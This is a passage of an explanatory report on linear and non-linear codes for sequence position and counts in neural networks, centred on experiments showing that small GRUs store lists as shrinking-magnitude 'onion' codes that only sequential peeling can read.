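# Non-linear and multi-scale codes for sequence position in neural networks

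## What does it mean to store position linearly, and what are the alternatives?

Neural networks that process sequences such as text or audio need information about order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so a language model that kept only a count of each word could not distinguish them. A model that writes text in lines of fixed width also needs a running estimate of how many characters are already on the current line. Engineers often supply a position signal at the input, but training determines the format in which the network carries this information from step to step, and researchers have to work out that format afterwards from the network's activations, which are long lists of numbers.

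The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, under which a network stores each fact as its own direction in a high-dimensional space. Positions and counts are good test cases for this hypothesis because they are easy to define exactly and to vary, and because several networks store them in some other way.

### Basic vocabulary

The network's input is a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or, in artificial tasks, arbitrary symbols. At each step the network holds a vector of numbers, its *activation*. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single activation, the *hidden state*, which has to contain everything about the past that later steps will use. A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a separate activation for each token, called the *residual stream*, and each layer adds to it.

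An activation is a vector of d numbers, which can also be treated as an arrow in d-dimensional space. A *direction* is an arrow of length one. The inner product ⟨x, v⟩, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, measures how far an activation x extends along a direction v. Two directions are *orthogonal* if their inner product is zero, in which case moving an activation along one doesn't change how far it extends along the other. A *subspace* is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen directions. For example, two orthogonal directions give a flat sheet through the origin.

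A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some quantity from activations. A linear probe may use only a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant. If it succeeds, a weighted sum can extract the information from the activations, but the network may not use that information. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) also points out that classes a linear probe can separate need not differ by one consistent direction that could be used for editing. An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes an activation, lets the network finish its computation, and compares the output with what the hypothesis predicted.

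Two other tools can find structure in activations without a target quantity. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the orthogonal direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If the first few directions account for nearly all the variation, the activations lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. A crosscoder does the same across several layers. Each dictionary entry is a *sparse feature*, active on only a few inputs.

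### The linear representation hypothesis

The version that most later work cites comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use "feature" loosely, for a property of the input that the network picks out, and they call a representation linear if features correspond to directions. When feature i has direction vᵢ and is present with strength aᵢ, the activation is the sum

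x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

The features may be complicated, non-linear functions of the input, as "this text is in French" surely is. Only the step from features to activation has to be a sum. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. This matters a lot for counts, because a character count can be treated as one feature with many values or as many yes-or-no features, such as "the number of characters is 42".

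Such a code lets each feature be read and edited independently. If the directions are orthogonal, the inner product ⟨x, vᵢ⟩ returns aᵢ, and adding (c − aᵢ)vᵢ sets feature i to the value c. Neither operation changes the other features or depends on their values. A space of n dimensions has room for only n orthogonal directions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal ones grows exponentially with n, so a network can hold more features than it has dimensions if a little interference between them is acceptable. This is called superposition.

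Elhage and colleagues also gave reasons to expect linear codes. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can read a linearly stored feature in one step, while features stored in other ways would take extra layers to decode. Linear codes may also help a network generalise to inputs far from its training data. These arguments concern what is easy and natural for a network, so they allow for exceptions when it has few dimensions for the features it must store.

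"Linear" itself has several meanings, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three of them:

- Subspace: the difference between "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman", and so on for every such pair.
- Measurement: a linear probe can predict the value of the concept.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

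For concepts with two values, they proved that the subspace property leads to the other two. The property yields a probe when stated for the vectors of output words, and an edit when stated for the vectors of contexts. With the right inner product, the two directions coincide. Position has many values, so these results don't automatically apply to it, and a network could well store position linearly in one of the three senses but not in another.

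Versions of the hypothesis differ in how much of a network they cover. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form, on which "some or many" features have linear directions, from a strong form, on which "all (or the vast majority of)" features do. Smith considered the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because confirming that some features are linear, however many, doesn't show what the rest look like. Later authors usually shorten the strong form to "all", which a single genuine exception would refute, though it would not refute "the vast majority". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use the shortened version and observe that it makes the strong form the easier of the two to refute.

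### Binding an item to its place is a different problem from representing the place

Discussions of position tend to conflate two problems. *Binding* means recording which item is in which position, so that "ab" and "ba" produce different activations. Representing a *position or count variable* means storing the number itself, such as a token's index or the number of characters since the last newline, whether or not an item is bound to it.

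A solution to one is no solution to the other. Suppose a network has a vector e(a) for the token a, a vector e(b) for the token b, and a perfectly good vector pⱼ for each position j. To store the sequence (a, b, a) in one activation, it might add up all the tokens and all their positions:

e(a) + p₁ + e(b) + p₂ + e(a) + p₃

The result contains two a's, one b and the positions 1, 2 and 3, but it doesn't record which token is at which position, so it is identical for (a, a, b) and (b, a, a). Conversely, a network can bind tokens to places without storing a number for position, by treating the contents of each place differently, as in the next examples.

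Binding matters most in a recurrent network, where one hidden state has to hold the whole sequence. In a transformer, each token has its own residual stream, so a single vector e(a) + p₃ can represent "a, in third place", and the main question becomes how the number 3 is encoded. Elhage and colleagues explicitly set binding aside, so the best-known statement of the hypothesis offers little guidance on that half of the subject.

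### Three tokens in one vector

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways of binding, and the simplest family in their survey covers most of what follows. To store an ordered pair (x, y), choose two different matrices A and B and form r = Ax + By. Swapping x and y now changes the result. For three tokens the recipe becomes

h = A₁e(a) + A₂e(b) + A₃e(a)

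and the codes differ only in the choice of matrices. Take e(a) = (1, 0) and e(b) = (0, 1). If every matrix leaves its input alone, h is the plain sum (2, 1), and the order is gone.

In a *separate-subspace code* each matrix copies its token into coordinates reserved for that position:

h = (1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0)

The middle two coordinates alone give the middle token. Overwriting them with (1, 0) changes that token to *a*, whatever it was before, and leaves its neighbours unchanged. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks store position this way. This takes many dimensions, because every position needs room for the whole vocabulary. With thirty symbols on thirty axes and nine positions, the code needs 270 dimensions.

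A network can use fewer dimensions by letting the reserved regions overlap. Wattenberg and Viégas note that if the matrices are random rotations, the copies of a token in different slots are nearly orthogonal even when the slots share the same space. One can still read a slot with an inner product, though the errors grow with the length of the list. They also warn that a sparse autoencoder applied to such activations would probably find "a in first place" and "a in second place" as unrelated dictionary entries, even though these are "echoes" of one token that differ only in the slot.

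A *magnitude code* goes further and gives all positions the same directions. Each matrix merely shrinks its input, by a larger factor for each later position. With a factor of one tenth per step,

h = e(a) + 0.1 e(b) + 0.01 e(a) = (1.01, 0.1)

which takes two dimensions where the separate-subspace code took six. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, reported a code of this type in small recurrent networks and named it an *onion representation*, because one reads it by peeling. The largest entry of (1.01, 0.1) is the first, so the first token is a. Subtract e(a) to get (0.01, 0.1). Now the second entry is the largest, so the next token is b. Subtract 0.1 e(b), and (0.01, 0) remains, which is a again.

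No shortcut goes straight to the middle token. This table gives the second coordinate of h for all eight sequences of length three:

| Sequence | aaa | aab | aba | abb | baa | bab | bba | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.11 |
| Middle token is b | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

The first coordinate is always 1.11 minus the second, so it adds no information. Any weighted sum of the two rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant along the row, while the correct answer switches three times. A linear probe with a single threshold therefore cannot get it right, although a threshold at one half works for the first token.

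Editing this code is easier than reading it. Adding 0.1 (e(a) − e(b)) turns (1.01, 0.1) into (1.11, 0), the code for (a, a, a). A step ten times as long in the same direction would edit the first token, so the size of the step selects the position. Unlike the overwrite in the separate-subspace code, this edit is correct only if the old token was b.

The activation here is still a sum of token vectors with fixed coefficients, so the storage is linear in that narrow sense, but a linear decoder can no longer read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) draws this distinction in general, between linear representation (the network embeds features linearly) and linear accessibility (a linear decoder can recover them). Suppose there are m possible features with at most k present at once. If the decoder may be non-linear, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions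 are enough. A linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), and on the order of k² log m is enough. For a stored sequence, k is its length, so the number of dimensions needed for linear readout grows roughly with the square of the length. A small network that has to remember a fairly long sequence can therefore benefit from using a non-linear readout instead.

A magnitude code needs fewer dimensions but more precision. The factor doesn't have to be one tenth. If each symbol has its own axis, any factor below one half keeps all sequences distinct, because the later tokens then add up to less than the token before them. But at a factor of 0.4, the ninth token is only about 1/1,500 the size of the first, and at 0.1 it is one hundred-millionth the size. Noise of that size erases the end of the sequence while leaving the beginning readable.

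Elhage and colleagues had considered a similar code in an appendix. It packs two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into one number t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z, where Z is a whole number and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With Z = 10, the pair 0.74 and 0.35 becomes 0.735, which keeps the first digit of x followed by the digits of y. They doubted that networks use such packing widely. A network would have to unpack the values before it could compute with them, it could only approximate the jumps in the rounding function with steep slopes, and packing and unpacking might use more neurons than they save. The first objection seems weaker for a recurrent network that only has to repeat a sequence in order, because it needs only the outermost layer at each step.

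In a *spiral code*, each successive matrix shrinks its token more and rotates it further. Tokens at neighbouring positions therefore differ in both direction and size, and either can indicate position, whereas the pure magnitude code uses only size.

### A count from 1 to 150

In the second problem, a network has to hold a single count between 1 and 150, with no item attached. To compare codes fairly, we limit every activation vector to a length of at most 1, because otherwise any code could become more precise just by using longer vectors. We then measure precision by the smallest distance between the vectors for any two counts, since noise larger than half that distance can turn one count into the other.

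| Code | Dimensions | Smallest distance between two counts |
|---|---|---|
| One axis, evenly spaced from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| One sine and cosine pair, period 150 | 2 | 0.042 |
| Two pairs, periods 150 and 10 | 4 | 0.29 |
| Three pairs, periods 150, 40 and 10 | 6 | 0.37 |
| Curve of free shape | a few | depends on how the curve bends |
| 150 orthogonal axes | 150 | 1.41 |

The most literal reading of "a direction for the count" is a single axis. One inner product recovers the number, and adding a fixed vector raises it by one. But 150 values must fit close together on a short line. A weighted sum of one coordinate can only rise or fall with the count, so a single neuron of the usual kind can respond to "more than 42" but not to "about 42". Comparing counts is also harder, because transformers compare activations by inner products, and on one axis the inner product is largest for two extreme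 counts on the same side, whether or not they are equal.

With 150 orthogonal axes, one for each count, a weighted sum can pick out any count or set of counts, and equal counts always match best. But this takes 150 dimensions, and every further quantity of the same kind, such as the width of the line, needs its own set. Superposition could reduce the number of dimensions, since only one count is present at a time and interference would stay small. Every count is also equally far from every other, so 42 is no closer to 43 than to 150, and whatever the network learns about 42 has to be learned again for 43.

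A *curve* in a few dimensions falls between a straight line and a code with a separate dimension for each count. Each count is a point on the curve, neighbouring counts are neighbouring points, and the curve bends so that distant counts point in different directions. Movement along it has one degree of freedom, however many dimensions the bends occupy. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a curve of this kind for the count of characters on a line of text, and argues that N orthogonal dimensions are wasteful for a count up to N and that one dimension is not expressive enough. In this report, *count manifold* means such a curve, the path that the average activation follows as the count increases. The curve can represent counts more precisely than a straight segment inside the same ball because it is longer and so has more room for, say, 150 points. A weighted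 sum of the activations can respond most strongly near a count of 42, but it will usually respond a little at other counts too. A curve may also drift steadily in one direction while it winds through others, in which case a linear probe would recover the count quite well even though the code is far from a straight line.

A set of *sine and cosine pairs* traces a curve with a prescribed shape. For a period T, the pair (cos 2πc/T, sin 2πc/T) moves around a circle once every T counts. One pair with period 150 places neighbours about three times as far apart as the single axis does, but it also places 150 next to 1. Adding a second pair with period 10 increases the distance between neighbours to 0.44. However, the fast pair has the same value for counts that differ by ten, so only the slow pair separates them, by 0.29. A network with this code would mistake 42 for 52 more readily than for 43.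 Adding a third pair with period 40 makes neighbours the closest counts again, at 0.37.

With the prescribed shape, adding n to the count rotates each pair of coordinates by an angle that doesn't depend on the starting count, so one matrix can add n to any count. The inner product of the vectors for two counts depends only on the difference between the counts, which is useful for comparisons such as "five characters before the limit".

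### Two senses of "multi-scale"

The magnitude code and the sine and cosine code can both be called "multi-scale", but in different senses. In the magnitude code, the scales are orders of magnitude within one space. The same directions carry one token at size 1, another at 0.1 and another at 0.01, and the code doesn't repeat. In the sine and cosine code, which is periodic, the scales are wavelengths. A long-wavelength pair gives the count roughly, shorter-wavelength pairs give it more finely, and the pairs can all have the same size. Elhage's packing of two numbers into one belongs with the magnitude code.

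The separate-subspace code, the single axis and the 150 orthogonal axes are not multi-scale in either sense. A spiral code has several orders of magnitude by construction, but it has several wavelengths only if different parts of the space rotate at different speeds. A count manifold has several wavelengths to the extent that its coordinates oscillate at different rates. Its definition does not require this, so one has to check each network.

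## Can a recurrent network mark position by magnitude instead of direction?

The arithmetic of a magnitude code shows only that a vector can store a sequence this way. The evidence that training produces such a code comes from Csordás and colleagues, who presented it in November 2024 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language-processing networks. They had expected small recurrent networks to store each token in its own subspace, and turned to magnitudes after that hypothesis and a second one failed to explain the smallest networks.

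### The repeat task

Each network reads a list of one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols with repeats allowed, followed by a special token that marks the end. It then has to output the same tokens in the same order. Because the list is random, no token helps to predict its neighbours, so the hidden state at the end of the list has to hold all of them. All the experiments examine or edit that vector.

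During the output phase, each token the network produces becomes its next input. This is called autoregressive decoding, and language models generate text the same way. The term *feedback* below refers to this return of the network's own output as input.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks on a million random lists and tested them on 5,000 others that did not occur in training. The test therefore included almost no short lists, since only 27,930 lists of three tokens or fewer exist and the training set covered nearly all of them. They used hidden states of 48, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 numbers and trained five networks of each size. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right. The average score was 0.95 at size 48, 0.97 at size 64 and 1.00 at every larger size, so all the networks have a workable way to store order.

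### How a gate sets the size of a token

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), a design from *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014). The better-known LSTM (long short-term memory) carries two vectors from step to step where a GRU carries one, which makes a GRU easier to edit. From the input vector xₜ and the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁, a GRU computes

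zₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

rₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

uₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b₃)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

The W, U and b are learned weights. The function σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector uₜ is the new content on offer, and the reset gate rₜ controls how much of the old state goes into it. The update gate zₜ then mixes old and new. Where its value is 1, the new content replaces the old, and where it is 0, the old content stays. (The 2014 paper used the opposite convention, in which an active update gate preserves the old content.)

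The hidden state starts at zero, so after three tokens each entry of it equals

h₃ = z₁(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)u₁ + z₂(1 − z₃)u₂ + z₃u₃

The gate values alone determine the weight of each token's content. Three patterns of gate values illustrate the possibilities for a single entry:

| Gate at steps 1, 2, 3 | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 | Weight of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
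| 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A constant gate gives ordinary forgetting, with the newest token largest, which would suit a network that had to output the list in reverse. If the gate closes gradually, each new token enters with less weight than the one before, and the first stays largest. When all entries follow this pattern together, they form a magnitude code. A gate that stays fully open and then shuts freezes its entry at the last token before it shut. If different groups of entries shut at different steps, each group holds one position, which gives a separate-subspace code. The same GRU equations can therefore produce either code. This account is slightly simplified, because u₂ depends on the earlier state as well as on the second token.

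### Looking for one subspace per position

The first hypothesis, based on the linear representation hypothesis, was that each position has its own subspace of the final hidden state. Csordás and colleagues tested this with *interchange interventions*. They ran the network on two inputs, copied part of one input's activation into the other's, and checked whether the output changed as predicted. For example, if the base list is (x, d, y, c) and the source list is (b, q, a, r), copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from source to base should make the network output (b, d, a, c).

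The difficulty is to know which part to copy, since the subspaces need not line up with individual entries of the hidden state. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns the answer by gradient descent:

1. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R, which gives them new coordinates.
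2. Overwrite the base's coordinates for the chosen positions with those of the source.
3. Rotate back and let the network produce its output from the edited activation.
4. Adjust R to bring the output closer to the target list, and repeat with other lists.

The network's own weights stay fixed. The original DAS required researchers to specify in advance how many coordinates a variable occupies, and they had to find the number by trial. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced that search with a learned mask. Csordás and colleagues also learned the assignment, using a table with a row for each rotated coordinate and ten columns, nine for the positions and one for "none". Each coordinate is assigned to exactly one column. Gradient descent normally can't train a discrete choice like this, so they used Gumbel-softmax, which makes a hard choice when computing the output but trains as if the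 choice were gradual.

They let the sizes vary because training might give more room to the early positions, since every list has a first token but only one in nine has a ninth. The "none" column allows for other contents, such as the length of the list. DAS commonly includes such a leftover block, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as holding activity that is irrelevant to the behaviour. In the repeat task, though, it could hold something relevant, because the network has to stop at the right place.

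The search worked for large networks, with success rates of 1.00 at size 1,024 and 0.91 at size 512. The rate fell to 0.18 at size 256 and was 0.00 at sizes 48 and 64. Yet those small networks repeat lists almost perfectly, so they must store the order somehow.

### Looking for pairs of neighbouring tokens

The second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens instead of single tokens, so the list (a, b, c, d) would be stored as ab, bc and cd. After the network outputs b, it receives b as input, so it would only have to find the stored pair that begins with b and output the second member. Pairs alone are not enough when a symbol recurs, because in (a, b, a, c) both ab and ac begin with a. The trained networks handle such lists, so even a network that stores pairs must have some further mechanism, which Csordás and colleagues did not identify.

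Changing one token now means changing two pairs. Replacing c in (a, b, c, d) requires overwriting both bc and cd, and the source list must have the same neighbours, b and d, around the new token. The researchers therefore changed only one token per test. Replacing several would have meant copying most of the hidden state, so success would have proved little.

Pair subspaces account for nearly all cases at size 256 (a success rate of 0.97), about half at size 128 (0.54), and almost none at sizes 48 and 64 (0.01).

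### Tokens at shrinking scales

The researchers then plotted the update gates. In networks of size 1,024, individual entries closed sharply, some early and some late, as in the last row of the gate table above. In networks of size 64, all entries closed gradually and together. This suggested that the small networks use a magnitude code.

To test the idea, they edited the final hidden state by addition. The edit replaces the token at position j, with learned vector x, by another token with learned vector x̂:

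h′ = h + s ⊙ (x̂ − x)

s = gγʲ + βj + b

The scale s depends only on the position j. Its main part is gγʲ, which is multiplied by γ at every step and so shrinks if γ is below 1. The term βj adds a linear change, and b adds a constant. All four parameters are vectors with one value per entry of the hidden state, so each entry can have its own curve. The researchers fitted these vectors, along with one vector for each of the 30 symbols, and again kept the network fixed.

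| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token subspaces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Token-pair subspaces | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude code | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At size 64, the magnitude edit succeeds in 87% of cases, while the subspace edits almost never succeed. When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ = 1 and β = 1 as a control, the success rate fell to 21%. In that case s equals g + b + j, which still rises by 1 with each position in every entry. The drop therefore shows that a learned curve matters, but testing an edit that ignores position altogether would require β = 0.

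The rows are not perfectly comparable because the test of single-token subspaces changes about half the positions at once and requires the whole list to come out right, while the other two tests change one token. This difference may explain part of the gap at size 256, but it can't explain the results for the smallest networks, where the pair edit also fails even though it changes only one token at a time. The magnitude edit's better results also don't come from having more parameters to tune. At size 64, its token vectors and scales together have 2,176 degrees of freedom, while a rotation has 2,016 and the assignment table adds another 640.

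A more serious worry is that DAS might work badly in a small space. Csordás and colleagues checked this by applying it to networks of the same size that had learned the task without feedback. The pair edit reached 0.95 in these networks at size 64, so DAS can find subspaces in 64 dimensions when they exist.

### A toy model by hand

The edit shows that adding a suitably scaled vector changes the right token. It is less obvious how a network could recover a whole list from such a sum, so Csordás and colleagues built a toy model that does only this. The model has a memory vector and a separate number, the current scale. At each step it adds the input vector times the scale to the memory, then multiplies the scale by γ = 0.4. When the list ends, the scale jumps to −1 and again shrinks toward zero, so the same rule now subtracts each token fed back to the model.

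Let e(a) = (1, 0) and e(b) = (0, 1), and store the list (b, a, a):

| Step | Change to the memory | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read b | + 1 · e(b) | (0, 1) |
| Read a | + 0.4 · e(a) | (0.4, 1) |
| Read a | + 0.16 · e(a) | (0.56, 1) |
| Second entry is largest: output b | − 1 · e(b) | (0.56, 0) |
| First entry is largest: output a | − 0.4 · e(a) | (0.16, 0) |
| First entry is largest: output a | − 0.16 · e(a) | (0, 0) |

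The two a's lie on the same axis and add up to 0.56, but the sum alone is not enough to recover their separate values. The reader separates them by using the schedule of scales to subtract 0.4 before the next read.

The limit of one half on the factor comes from the worst case, a first token followed by copies of some other symbol, all piling up on one axis. For b followed by any number of a's, the a-axis holds at most

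γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

and b is at size 1. The reader outputs b first only if γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means γ < 0.5. With γ = 0.4 the a's never exceed 0.67. With γ = 0.6, the list (b, a, a) still works, because the a's reach 0.96, but in (b, a, a, a) they reach 1.18 and the reader outputs a first. At exactly 0.5 the method would still work for nine tokens, with a margin of only 1/256. Once the reader has removed the first token, what remains is a shrunken copy of the same problem, so the one condition covers every later step.

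Even the smallest of the real networks has 48 dimensions, enough to give each of the 30 symbols its own axis, as this reasoning requires. The toy model learns only the token vectors and the output layer, and all five trained versions reached perfect accuracy.

The toy model is simpler than a GRU because its scale sits outside the memory and works as a clock, while a GRU has to keep everything in one vector. The GRU's gates depend only on the current token and the previous hidden state, and random tokens carry no information about the step. If the gates close steadily as the list goes on, the hidden state must therefore also contain some signal of position in the list. The experiments on the repeat task don't establish how the network represents that signal.

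### How small can a token get?

The toy model's ninth token is scaled by only 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. Yet Csordás and colleagues found that networks easily learn magnitude codes in bf16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. In bf16, the next number after 1 is roughly 1.008.

If the first and ninth tokens are the same symbol, their shared axis should hold 1.0007, which bf16 rounds to 1, so the ninth token is lost. An eighth token, at 0.0016, would be lost in the same way. This happens only when a late token shares an axis with a much larger early one. A value of 0.0007 on an empty axis is no problem, because a floating-point format can represent very small numbers and loses their digits only when it adds them to large ones. The toy code would therefore fail in bf16 on some long lists with repeats and work on the others.

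The researchers suggest that the real networks escape this limit because many entries of the hidden state carry the same information and act as an ensemble. This is plausible because rounding errors differ between entries, so a weighted sum over many of them can preserve a small contribution that any single entry would lose. However, they did not test this explanation, and they call the capacity of these codes unclear. The factor 0.4 was also chosen for the toy model rather than measured in a trained GRU. Breaking down the small networks' remaining errors by position, and by whether a symbol recurs, would directly test whether precision limits these networks.

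### Reading the list back out

If the small networks use a magnitude code, a probe that reads all positions at once should fail, and one that removes tokens in order should succeed. Csordás and colleagues trained five kinds of probe on the final hidden state. A linear probe and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small non-linear network, each output the entire list at once. Two more were new GRUs, one with feedback and one without. The last was a *peeling probe*, which repeatedly classifies the largest remaining token, looks up a learned vector for it, and subtracts that vector at the scale for the current position, using the same scale formula as in the edit.

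The table gives their accuracy on networks of size 64, both for the original networks and for the ones that learned the task without feedback:

| Reader | Networks trained with feedback | Networks trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| MLP probe | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| New GRU, no feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| New GRU, with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Peeling probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |

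These scores must refer to whole lists, because guessing single tokens out of 30 would already give about 0.03.

The linear probe's failure is expected from the geometry. The MLP's failure is more informative because it shows that not every modestly non-linear probe can read the code. With two symbols, the correct answer for the middle token of three switches only three times as the stored number rises, but for the ninth token of nine it would switch 511 times. A network with one hidden layer would need a great many neurons to fit that many switches, while a reader that peels off one token at a time makes only one easy decision at each step.

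A new GRU without feedback still recovers a quarter of the lists, so the results support a weaker conclusion than the one Csordás and colleagues draw, that decoding a magnitude code without feedback is impossible. Such a GRU could in principle keep its last guess in its hidden state and subtract it there, though this was evidently hard to learn.

A high score for the peeling probe also proves little by itself, because the probe works just as well on the networks in the right-hand column, which a linear probe can read too. The evidence for a magnitude code comes from the left-hand column, where peeling works but direct readout does not.

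The peeling probe can also be used to edit a hidden state. It splits the state into a list of token vectors plus a remainder, and a weighted sum of these parts gives the state back. One can therefore exchange a single token vector between two lists and rebuild the state. Csordás and colleagues showed algebraically that the unchanged parts cancel, which reduces the exchange to the earlier addition, s ⊙ (x̂ − x). So the magnitude code is still modular, in that one can replace any token and leave the rest alone, even though identifying the old token takes a non-linear procedure. Unlike DAS, which transplants content from the network's own activation on another list, the magnitude edit uses vectors from a table that the researchers trained for the purpose.

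### Too few dimensions, or the help of feedback?

Csordás and colleagues suggest that a small network learns this code because its capacity is limited. By their count, a separate-subspace code must distinguish 300 directions. Thirty symbols times nine positions makes only 270, but they may have counted a tenth slot, as their assignment table does. Either number is far more than 64 dimensions. A magnitude code needs only 30 directions, at different scales.

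The networks without feedback, which receive only a meaningless filler token during the output phase, complicate this account. They have the same 64 dimensions and must distinguish the same 270 combinations as the networks with feedback, but they solve the task perfectly, scoring 1.00 against 0.97, and a linear probe can largely read their code. Swaps of token pairs succeed in 95% of cases, swaps of single tokens in 37%, and the magnitude edit in 41%, less than half its success rate on the networks with feedback. From size 128 upwards, single-token swaps succeed every time.

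Sixty-four dimensions are enough for a form of subspace code, because the directions for the 270 combinations need not be orthogonal and only nine are in use at once. A shortage of room therefore can't have forced networks of that size to use the magnitude code. Feedback makes the magnitude code easier to learn, because the network gets each token back just when it needs to subtract it and doesn't have to learn another way to move to the next position. Size also matters, since large networks with feedback still learn subspaces. The capacity argument looks strongest at size 48, where the networks without feedback averaged only 0.88 and varied widely between runs, while those with feedback reached 0.95. None of the edits works well on the size-48 networks without feedback (the best reaches 0.24), so nobody knows how those networks store the list.

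### What the magnitude edit cannot distinguish

The magnitude edit succeeds in 94% of cases at size 1,024 (last row of the table of edits), on networks that demonstrably have a separate subspace for each position. This was among the least expected results in these experiments. If the edit works on both magnitude codes and codes with separate subspaces, its success can't show which one a network uses.

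Csordás and colleagues offer an explanation based on the gates, which in all the networks start open and close in order as the list goes on. Because the edit has a separate decay factor for each entry of the hidden state, it can combine fast and slow decays to imitate gates that close at different times, well enough to produce the right output. The formula is more flexible than the name "magnitude code" suggests. With suitable signs, its exponential and linear terms can make an entry's scale rise to a peak at a middle position and then fall, which comes close to reserving that entry for that position.

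Because the edit has the same flexibility in small networks, its 87% success rate at size 64 is compatible with a code in which direction changes along with magnitude. For example, if one entry shrinks by half per step and another by nine tenths, the token vector (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.1) and then (0.25, 0.01), so its direction changes at each step. The gate plots favour a pure magnitude code, because at size 64 the entries close at the same time, but the plots are descriptive and the success rates don't test whether direction stays fixed.

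Three results together support a magnitude code in the smallest networks. Subspace swaps fail there but work on networks of the same size without feedback, direct readout fails where peeling succeeds, and the gates close in step. I find it hard to think of a code with separate subspaces that would produce all three. The middle sizes are less clear. The paper's introduction lists size 128 among the networks with position-specific subspaces, but at that size single-token swaps succeed in 1% of cases, pair swaps succeed in 54%, and a linear probe reads 31% of the lists. This looks more like a mixture of codes, or a transition between them. At size 256, a linear probe reads 89% of lists while single-token swaps mostly fail. This would be expected if the network stores pairs, because a probe can read a token from either pair that contains it, while an edit has to change both.

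### Small networks and fixed order

Csordás and colleagues offer their result as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, though whether it is one depends on what counts as linear. It is also limited evidence about networks in general, because the code appeared only in hidden states of 64 numbers or fewer, or perhaps 128, on a task with random symbols and at most nine positions. The researchers argue that large language models are under similar pressure, because they handle an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream. That is a reason to look for such codes there. But a transformer doesn't need to pack a whole sequence into one vector, so the pressure toward this kind of binding is weaker.

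The code also suits only some uses. The network has to read tokens in order, subtracting each one before reading the next. If it subtracts the wrong token at the first step, the error is larger than anything stored after it. Csordás and colleagues note that the code works for repeating a list forwards or backwards but not for retrieving items in arbitrary order. Most of what a language model does with earlier text is retrieval in arbitrary order, such as finding the noun that a pronoun refers to.

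They tested only GRUs but expected to find similar codes in other gated recurrent networks, including LSTMs. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) later found the shrinking magnitudes again in an LSTM that repeats English words, and also found that the direction rotates from one position to the next.

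## Do recurrent networks trained on other tasks use the same code?

Most real sequences have more structure than the random lists of the repeat task. In English words, vowels and consonants tend to alternate and many combinations of sounds never occur, so a network can partly predict one sound from the others. Momeni and colleagues used their word-repeating LSTM to test whether networks that learn from such sequences also use the magnitude code. Networks trained on other memory and counting tasks use different codes.

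### A network that repeats English words

The network has an encoder, which reads a word one phoneme (speech sound) at a time, and a decoder, which has to produce the same phonemes from the encoder's final state. Each is an LSTM with 128 units, and the vocabulary has 42 phonemes. Other researchers had already trained the network on the 30,000 most frequent English words, choosing the smallest network that could repeat all of them. It also repeats 97% of made-up words that follow English sound patterns, so it has learned more than a word list.

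An LSTM updates a cell state c at each step and computes its hidden state h from it:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ uₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

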